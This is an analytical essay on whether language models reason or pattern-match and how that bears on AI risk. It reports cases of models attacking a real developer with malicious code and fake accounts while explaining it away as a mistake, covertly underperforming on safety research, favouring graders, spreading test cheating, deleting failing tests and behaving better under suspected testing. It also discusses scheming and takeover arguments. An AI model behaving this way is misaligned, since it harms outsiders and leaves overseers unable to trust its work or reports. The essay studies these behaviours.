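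Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Let $w$ be the probability of another round after each one. The expected totals for always cooperating and always defecting are

$$V_C=\frac{3}{1-w},\qquad V_D=5+\frac{w}{1-w}$$

With a 90% chance of another round, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. With a 25% chance, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3. A player who calculates should therefore become less cooperative as matches get shorter.

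Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, retaliated against defectors and cooperated much less when matches were likely to end soon. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which badly hurt their results among hostile opponents, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive. Payne and Alloui-Cros read nearly 32,000 of the models' explanations and found that they often referred to the likely length of the match and the opponent's strategy.

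The Gemini result looks like inference, since its play changed with a number that affected which strategy was best. An unfamiliar game would provide stronger evidence, because textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma and many mention that short matches favour defection. OpenAI's models presumably had access to the same textbooks, so knowing the theory evidently doesn't guarantee that a model applies it. The models had nothing to hide in the tournaments, and the experimenters gave them the goal of scoring points.

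### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, a model deceived people outside a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could attack computer networks. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests were deliberately run with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

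XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 forbidden actions on the real internet in 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then thought the target network might use software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a suitable project there by a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 described the problem as an honest mistake, appeared to fix it and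 then tried to put the malicious code back. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the model considered returning under a new identity. The developer never accepted the change, and the attempt ended only when the run reached its token limit. AISI found no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 pursued its goal through every setback, although AISI had assigned that goal. Choosing how to pursue it took more inference than anything in the staged emails. The model had to anticipate what would reassure the developer, and it adjusted its story after a specific objection that nobody had scripted. Reports of similar attacks are common in the training text, so the model could have taken the outline from them, but if it had only been repeating an outline, it would probably have stopped making sense once a stranger intervened.

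The concealment was also real, but Mythos 5 was deceiving the developers, not AISI. Investigators could read in its chain of thought how it planned to disguise the code. By that measure it wasn't scheming, although Anthropic called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

It is much harder to judge what Mythos 5 knew about the situation. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Soon after the incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". If Mythos 5 had reasonably concluded that the developer was simulated, the attack would have resulted from a factual mistake and would hardly be a case of dangerous strategy.

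### What Mythos 5 did and what it said when asked

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary. The researchers made such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words like "persona" and added up to 16 statements or hints that the developer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real.

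They then used each version in two sets of runs. In one, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. In the other, they asked it directly about the developer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the additions had no visible effect on what it did. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A model that stopped one time in ten would continue in all 25 runs about 7% of the time, so a small effect is possible, but not a large one.

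When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs, so it hadn't simply failed to read the summary. It mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition, but facts that most people would think made the attack wrong had no effect. Three attacks in 25 runs is still a poor record for following a direct order, though such instructions normally appear in the user's prompt, not in a summary.

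Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same gap. They all frequently continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm a real person. The result partly depends on the question. When researchers asked just whether the developer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A related explanation is that the models are role-playing. A summary of a half-finished attack reads like the middle of a story about an attacker, which the model would naturally continue with more attacking, whereas a direct question prompts it to answer as a sensible adviser would. If so, the models persisted partly through imitation, even if the individual steps required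 inference. This explanation also fits the observation in XenoSpectrum that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but models almost never stopped once they had begun.

Mythos 5 often gave very poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although 2026 was the correct year.

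Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like these and found that every one supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including weaker Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more inclined to call the developer simulated as the task went on, without new evidence. The researchers conclude that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting the evidence to fit the conclusion that would let it finish the task.

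This seems likely, but the one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer was real, so mistakes about him would tend to favour the conclusion that he was simulated. A fairer test would include simulated targets and check whether Mythos 5 makes equally bad arguments that they are simulated, or any that they are real.

Mythos 5 chose skilfully how to mislead people but reasoned badly about who they were. Someone worried about AI risk can point to the skilful deception, while a sceptic can point to the bad reasoning as a failure of inference. Anthropic investigated similar incidents in its own tests, where a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation. In one incident, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's chain of thought made its actions sound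 legitimate.

### Why newer models attacked less

To find out how common such attacks are, AISI's team created 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column gives the main reason in the model's chain of thought when it didn't complete an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
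|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero but gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often even if its aims stayed the same. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on its text in 153 of 200 runs and might otherwise have scored higher.

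The later Claude models showed the behaviour less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioural test in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. If so, the models' better knowledge of their situation would make the behaviour harder to detect with the test, whether or not they meant to hide anything.

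*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which use tools for reading a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. It would be most useful to know how those choices would have differed without the suspicion, but Anthropic hasn't said.

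GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack if it thought someone could get hurt. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were made up. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had made a similar claim about a real person.

AISI chose unusual test conditions. The institute said its findings needed "caution and nuance", as The Record reported, and Willison (2026) noted that safety filters were missing. Some exercises were also faulty, according to XenoSpectrum, because the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs. Tasks that can only be completed by breaking a rule are likely to provoke rule-breaking, but they also occur in long projects at ordinary companies.

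### Worse work on safety research

Mythos 5 didn't hide its methods from its overseers, but *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports behaviour closer to that. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as research into making models more capable.

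Because the tasks were matched, their difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so the wording of the tasks alone didn't cause it either. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI hasn't identified, and was larger on tasks the model had ethical doubts about. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI concedes that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right.

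When a model refuses, researchers know that the work hasn't been done, but they can miss half-hearted work with an invented excuse, as OpenAI's monitors mostly did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed cases of sabotage of safety research in four earlier models, though two of them often refused to help. If the same kind of objection now leads models to underperform covertly, that is a change for the worse.

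Astra engaged in concealment and apparently had some knowledge of what the work was for. It is unclear whether a persistent goal lay behind its behaviour. Astra may have worked out that a weak effort would obstruct research it objected to. Or its doubts may have led it to imitate how people in its training text behave when they dislike an assignment, with no plan to affect the outcome. The six-point difference is consistent with both explanations. Researchers could test them by telling Astra that someone else would finish the work if it failed. If Astra was underperforming to stop the research, the difference should then shrink.

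### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which is normally close to what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by teaching versions of the reasoning model o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The researchers then checked whose wishes each version followed. The versions came from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and later ones followed the grader more often.

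The experiment is useful because it compares versions of the model from different stages. All the versions had read the same pretraining text, so stories about AI systems that chase rewards can't by themselves explain why later versions chased reward more. The models also had to apply a new belief about what the grader would reward, which requires at least a short inference. The study therefore gives good evidence for the first two parts, a goal that carries over between situations and the use of knowledge about one's own circumstances. It doesn't show concealment. A model that seeks reward would have a reason to deceive a grader if deception scored well, but this experiment measured only the models' preferences.

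### Cheating that spreads

Cheating on tests is now routine. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking skills. In November, Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* examined how cheating spreads among agents, which are copies of a model working on a task, often alongside others. Its 17 experiments, with plans registered in advance, used six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

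Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

Copying explains both the 94% and the weak effect of seeing a cheat rejected better than calculation does. An agent's input contained an example of how members of its team work, and the agent continued in the same way, just as a model continues a list in the format of the first few items. Calculation could explain the 94%, since the agents had just learned that cheating worked, but then seeing a cheat rejected should have deterred them, and it did little to prevent cheating. The agents still needed some inference to adapt the cheat to a new task.

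Explaining these results doesn't require a hidden goal or an attempt to deceive anyone, so most of the four parts are missing. The behaviour could still do a lot of damage in a company where thousands of agents check one another's work. It is the clearest case here of imitation creating a practical risk.

### Consistent or incoherent failure

If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should have something in common. If it fails because it loses track of what it is doing, they should be scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times. For an answer $y$ and a correct answer $y^*$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

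$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-y^*)^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[y]-y^*\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{variance}}$$

*Incoherence* here means the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

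Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across the tasks and models they tested. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so making models larger doesn't seem to remove the problem. The researchers expect future failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This fits well with the evidence that small errors build up over long calculations.

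The measure has a weakness when the failure is a deliberate act. Suppose a model deceives its user in a fraction $p$ of runs and behaves properly in the rest. Counting deception as 1 and proper behaviour as 0, the bias squared is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2+p(1-p)}=1-p$$

Rare failures score as incoherent on this measure, whatever caused them. A model that deceives its user in 5% of runs gets an incoherence of 0.95, even if it follows the same careful plan each time it deceives. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays with the 16 additions, so its incoherence in those replays is 0.

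The measure is also based only on results, and a persistent goal can lead to very different actions. Anthropic examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 broke the rules. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, the model repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of them, and elsewhere it set up a fake payment page or tried to log in to a real developer's account. Mythos 5 had the same assignment each time, so these actions make sense as different attempts to get the protected data, even though they look erratic side by side.

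*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a milder case from the company's internal use of a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after failures that its earlier tests hadn't caught, then restored limited access with monitoring of whole sequences of actions. This monitoring can detect that ten different steps all lead to the same forbidden result, which checking a single step or averaging over many runs would miss.

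## What each answer implies for AI risk

People can reconcile an incident like Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project with almost any view of what later models will do, so their predictions also depend on more general arguments. Some argue that models can't scheme because they only match patterns, while others argue that models will scheme because they can reason. Both arguments need premises that evidence about reasoning can't establish.

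### Whether a pattern matcher could scheme

The case for reassurance has two premises:

1. Scheming requires a model to draw inferences in situations unlike any in its training text.
2. Language models only match patterns, so they can't draw such inferences.

If both are true, language models won't scheme.

There is a good case for premise 1. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists the extra thinking a scheming model would have to do. It must work out that behaving well now will bring it power later, and keep checking whether apparent chances to escape are traps. If it also sabotages its overseers' work, it needs excuses and cover stories that stay consistent under scrutiny. The training text can't contain all the answers, because they depend on what the model's particular overseers know.

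Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, also regard deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This is a reasonable point about a single forward pass, but a reasoning model can write out a much longer chain. An overseer might then read the scheme, however.

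Premise 2 is harder to defend because "pattern matching" has several meanings, and it is hard to find one that makes the premise both true and reassuring. If the term means looking up stored text, the premise would rule out scheming but is false, because a lookup table couldn't have disproved Erdős's conjecture. If it means retrieving methods by their abstract structure, the premise may be true, but a model that can apply a proof technique from one field in another might do the same with a method of deception.

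Some people support premise 2 by saying that a language model only predicts the next token. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a confusion of levels. People predict sensations on the same level that a model predicts tokens, and they can still plot.

Even if premise 2 were true, a model could deceive people without working out how. It could copy a strategy from its training text, as Claude Opus 4 may have done with blackmail. A deception doesn't have to be original to work; criminals have been sending fake invoices for decades. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to deceive. Suppose a coding model happens to delete a failing test, and the grading program gives it full marks because all the remaining tests pass. Training then makes the model more likely to delete failing tests, whether or not it understood why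 the deletion raised its score. Agents can also pick up cheating from one another, as they did in Sumer Vaid's experiments.

Copied strategies should be easier to catch, because they break down where the situation differs from the story. A model that has taken its blackmail plot from thrillers may threaten someone who has no secret. But a clumsy strategy can still succeed if enough copies of the model try it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is

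$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.99$$

The harm a model causes doesn't depend on whether it reasoned or matched patterns. If it empties someone's bank account, that person loses the same amount of money in both cases.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a model that reasons badly in new situations probably can't keep up a long secret campaign against overseers who adapt to it. The model may still deceive people in familiar ways.

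### From reasoning to wanting

The alarming argument starts from the opposite view of what models can do:

1. The best models can reason generally, or soon will.
2. A general reasoner can work out that hiding its aims and acquiring resources would help with most goals.
3. So we should expect models to scheme.

Premise 2 is plausible, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for goals as different as curing malaria and collecting stamps. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because knowing how to reach a goal is different from having one. A toxicologist can know which poisons are hard to detect and have no wish to poison anyone. The argument also needs the premise that models have lasting goals.

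Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that such goals come with the ability to do difficult things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, whether or not it feels anything. Soares (2023) uses an example from Yudkowsky in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

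Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Long, difficult tasks involve obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system can complete them reliably only if it gets past each obstacle and then returns to the same target.
3. Behaving like this is what it means to want the target.
4. So training for success on long tasks produces systems that want things, though not necessarily the things their developers intended.
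5. For such a system, an attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence if a simple drug were enough, but they think curing ageing would need a system that plans its own research and doesn't give up. They use evolution to support the claim about unintended targets. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them desires for other things, such as hot meals, sharp axes and popular friends. Those desires served reproduction well until people invented contraception.

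The first three steps fit the evidence fairly well. METR attributes much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming better at adapting to mistakes, and OpenAI found that the persistence of a model built for long tasks gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. Step 5 is more doubtful, because a target can be limited. A model may work on a broken program through dozens of failures and then stop when the program runs, because its target came from the prompt and ended with the task. Mythos 5 persisted through every setback but mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition. But AISI gave Mythos 5 its goal, so a model doesn't need a goal of its own to do harm.

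A reviewer of Soares's post lists three possible ways to avoid the danger. A system might want to act with integrity strongly enough to override its other goal when the two conflict, as sometimes happens in people. Its developers might design its goals so that turning on people never looks attractive, though the reviewer doubts this is practical. Or companies could avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals without human involvement, but they are under economic pressure to build them.

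*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a stronger version of the alarming argument. It claims that nobody can build a genius engineer that isn't also a genius schemer, because a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. That premise fits badly with research on language models. The models' planning skill improved gradually, and models that prove new theorems still fall short on office work. If abilities arrive separately, a system could be brilliant at engineering but only mediocre at scheming.

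### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, they write, but without specific evidence there is no reason to believe it. They think the same is true of the theory that friendly chatbots are hiding alien motives. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

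They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can adjust only genes, which don't store what a person learns, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think upbringing is a closer parallel, since someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Their criticism is fair about the motives of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. It is weaker against Soares's claim about persistence, because researchers can test whether training on longer tasks makes models harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the bad behaviour the book lists, such as flattery and blackmail, is human rather than alien. That isn't very comforting, since a very powerful person with ordinary selfish motives could also be dangerous. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing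 systems. They wrote this in November 2025, and Mythos 5's fake accounts have since added another such precedent.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers can align AI by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because one that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to gain power gradually. They think these systems will pass through a stage in which they resemble Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that people can notice and correct problems during this stage. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, which AISI couldn't rule out for the newer Claude models, developers may notice and correct only the faults that appear in tests.

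### Carlsmith's one in four

Carlsmith is more cautious and more precise. He reserves the word "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model has to meet three conditions:

- It understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the *episode*, which is the period over which training pushes it to get good results.
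- It believes that scoring well now will bring power that serves this later goal.

His estimate of the probability is about 25%, but this applies to a model that already makes and carries out coherent plans, knows its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. It also assumes training methods like those of 2023. Carlsmith acknowledges that assuming goal-directedness isn't innocuous. Let $G$ mean that an otherwise similar model pursues goals coherently, and $S$ that it schemes. A model that doesn't pursue goals can't scheme in his sense, so

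$$P(S)=P(S\mid G)\,P(G)$$

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 25% but gives $G$ only a 40% probability should put the chance of scheming at 10%. Better reasoning may well make $G$ more likely, but not certain.

Much of the 25% comes from what Carlsmith calls the *counting argument*. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing what its trainers reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well in training would help it achieve any of them. Most of the possible models that score well are therefore schemers, so, other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of this argument, that there are so many ways to become a schemer that we should give the possibility a significant probability. He doesn't endorse the strict version because training may favour one kind of model over another.

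Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and in the experiment they cite, the training data contained only 992 problems. The number of functions that give the right answer to all 992 is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. The counting argument implies that training should produce one of them, yet real networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't assume every possible outcome is equally likely. A falling die can point in any direction, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They think this objection defeats the hazy version of the argument too.

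The parody does show that we can learn very little just by counting possibilities. But the success of neural networks on new problems isn't strong evidence against scheming. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on new problems, so researchers can see the fault and work on preventing it, but a schemer would answer new problems correctly for as long as it thought someone might be checking.

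Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal stored inside it. They think it learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that people sometimes describe these habits as a goal for convenience. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes plans for operations and another program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Generating more plans would more likely turn up one that exploits a flaw in the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery.

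This example makes it plausible that a powerful search can produce nonsense instead of a plot. But Claude adds numbers by combining simple shortcuts into a procedure that works, and many habits of getting around obstacles might similarly combine into the steady pursuit of a goal.

Carlsmith has doubts about whether scheming would serve a model's goals, since training might change the goal that the model was scheming to protect. By analogy, suppose you could earn a fortune for your favourite charity by stacking bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine constantly adjusted your brain to make you better at it. You might end up obsessed with bricks, or prefer a different charity.

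The extra thinking could also lower a schemer's scores, so that training worked against scheming. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read. The evidence about reasoning bears on his argument mainly because it helps show how large the disadvantage would be. Plotting in the background would be harder for a model that loses track of an eight-disk puzzle than for one that can find a new proof.

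### How far away a breakthrough might be

In June 2024, a writer who uses the name eggsyntax drew a conclusion from the sceptics' results that concerned time, not motives. eggsyntax (2024), in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, defined general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. The argument had two premises:

1. Dangerous AI would need general reasoning.
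2. Language models can't do it, and neither making them larger nor giving them tools will change that.

If both premises are true, dangerous AI is at least one significant breakthrough away. eggsyntax argued that a system that can't schedule a meeting is unlikely to carry out a coup. The essay treated premise 2 as an open question and cited failures in Blocksworld, scheduling and the ARC puzzles as the best evidence for it.

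That evidence held up for only four months. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax's update, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, where the previous best was 57.6%. On the renamed problems it solved 52.8%, where earlier models had managed at most 4.3%. It scored 21.2% on ARC, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, and a commenter had found many errors in the scheduling study. The update also gives revised estimates:

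| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they grow | 75% | 100% |
| A model alone solves 85% of ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation solves 85% of ARC with simple tools | 60% | 75% |
| The current design, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later introduction to the same series of posts, eggsyntax considers the question answered and sees no fundamental limit in the design of language models. If nothing unexpected slows progress, eggsyntax is 85% confident that they will contribute meaningfully to AI research and 80% confident that they will match most people at the large majority of mental tasks.

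The original argument was sound as a conditional, but it implies little about dates. OpenAI released o1-preview less than three months after eggsyntax's essay. If training models to write long chains of thought was the missing breakthrough, it was already nearly finished when the essay came out.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The timing argument could be based on this gap instead, but it would need a reason to expect the gap to last longer than the one in Blocksworld did.

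Lawrence Chan of METR made a similar demand of people who inferred fundamental limits from Apple's puzzles. He placed the Apple paper in a sixty-year tradition of criticizing neural networks. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer can't compute whether exactly one of two statements is true, though networks with more layers can. In Chan's view, later critics have tended to concede that neural networks do impressive things, show that they fail on some simple artificial task, and conclude that the impressive results were an illusion.

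Chan rejects the assumption that a system either reasons generally or merely memorises. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and he is almost certain that he would make a mistake writing out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves. He would write a program instead, as a model can. He thinks the useful question is how well a system's heuristics carry over to the tasks people care about. To believe in a fundamental limit, he would want a mathematical proof or strong trends in real data, together with a reason why researchers won't overcome it. He accepts that growing computing costs, sensitivity to wording or unreliability might be such limits.

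He seems right about what the puzzles can establish. But a fault that isn't fundamental can still hurt someone, and a model may be used for important decisions now even if it will be obsolete next year.

### Accidents without a plot

People can worry about unreliable models without believing that any model has a hidden goal:

1. Models sometimes fail when the wording changes or a task becomes long.
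2. Organisations are giving them control over systems in which failures are costly.
3. Tests can't cover every wording and situation, so some failures will first appear in real use.
4. So we should expect serious accidents, whether or not models scheme.

Premise 2 is already true in places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure and that safeguards are not keeping up.

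A short calculation supports premise 3. Suppose a model passes all of $n$ tests, drawn at random from the requests it will receive in use. With 95% confidence, its failure rate $p$ is then no higher than the value that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After a system passes 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

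If the tests don't resemble real requests, even this limit doesn't hold. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests in the tested wording and 5% of requests in unusual wording. If one real request in ten is unusual, the overall failure rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the rate in the tests.

One objection is that organisations will find the faults and fix them. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars and planes became much safer in this way, and so did language models between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This works best for faults that are frequent and easy to see. When a system is nearly always right, people tend to stop checking it, and a rare fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Copies of a model also tend to share its mistakes. A hundred hospitals using one model could all make the same error on the same day, and asking another copy to check the work might not help.

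Kapoor and his co-authors want society to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, and proposed *resilience* as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They treat alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. One reason they emphasise resilience is that they expect highly capable models to be widely available, so making some of them safe and restricting access to others won't be enough.

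They also want to reform institutions, not just preserve them. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials may become the bottleneck, and they would then ask how to make testing faster and more efficient.

Resilience could mean that a hospital can treat patients when its AI system is down, a bank can reverse a mistaken payment, or engineers can run a power station by hand. People can agree on such measures without agreeing on whether models reason. The measures protect better against accidents than against a scheming model, which could wait until the backup was not working. Slow organisational change is reassuring only if organisations are slow to hand control to AI, but Pendleton and colleagues describe infrastructure operators who are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves.

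### What each answer predicts

Each answer implies different behavior when a model does something wrong. The middle column describes a model that has general procedures but often misapplies them or loses track.

| | Mostly matches patterns | Reasons, but unreliably | Reasons generally and reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Familiar ones from text, training or other agents | Some new ones, mostly built from familiar parts | New ones that fit the situation |
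| Pursuit of a goal | Erratic once the situation stops resembling the examples | Steady at first, with more slips as the task gets longer | Steady, if the model has a lasting goal |
| Sensitivity to wording | High, even when the meaning stays the same | Moderate, and worse in long or strange texts | Low, unless the wording reveals something relevant |
| Safety tests | Carry over only to similar wordings and situations | Carry over to other wordings, but less well to longer tasks | Carry over well, unless the model has a reason to behave differently when watched |

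In an example of the last row, a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices and report its own mistakes. In each of 500 tests, the agent has just paid an invented supplier twice, and a manager asks whether anything went wrong. The agent admits the mistake every time. The company starts using the agent, and some weeks later it pays a real supplier twice.

If the agent mostly matches patterns, it may have learned only to confess mistakes when a manager asks about them. In the real job, nobody asks, and the agent instead gets a form with a column headed "exceptions". It leaves the column blank without meaning to hide anything. The company could have found this fault by testing more wordings and formats.

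An unreliable reasoner would understand what the column is for, but after 400 more invoices it might lose track of the double payment or wrongly decide that the second payment was for a different order. A test as long as the real job might reveal these errors, but testing more wordings wouldn't.

A reliable reasoner with no reason to hide the mistake would report it in both cases, and the 500 tests would be a good guide. But a reasoner with a lasting goal that depends on keeping control of the payments could notice that the suppliers in the tests don't exist, admit every mistake there and conceal the real one. More tests of the same kind would then make the company more confident without making it safer. A better safeguard would be to have someone compare the agent's reports with the bank's records.

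The company could also test for such a motive directly by changing a fact that affects whether concealment would work. In half of a new set of realistic tests, a document in the files would mention that the bank sends every statement to an outside auditor. If the agent leaves the column blank out of habit, it should do so equally often in both halves. If it is deliberately hiding its mistakes, it should report more of them when it can work out that the auditor would find them anyway.
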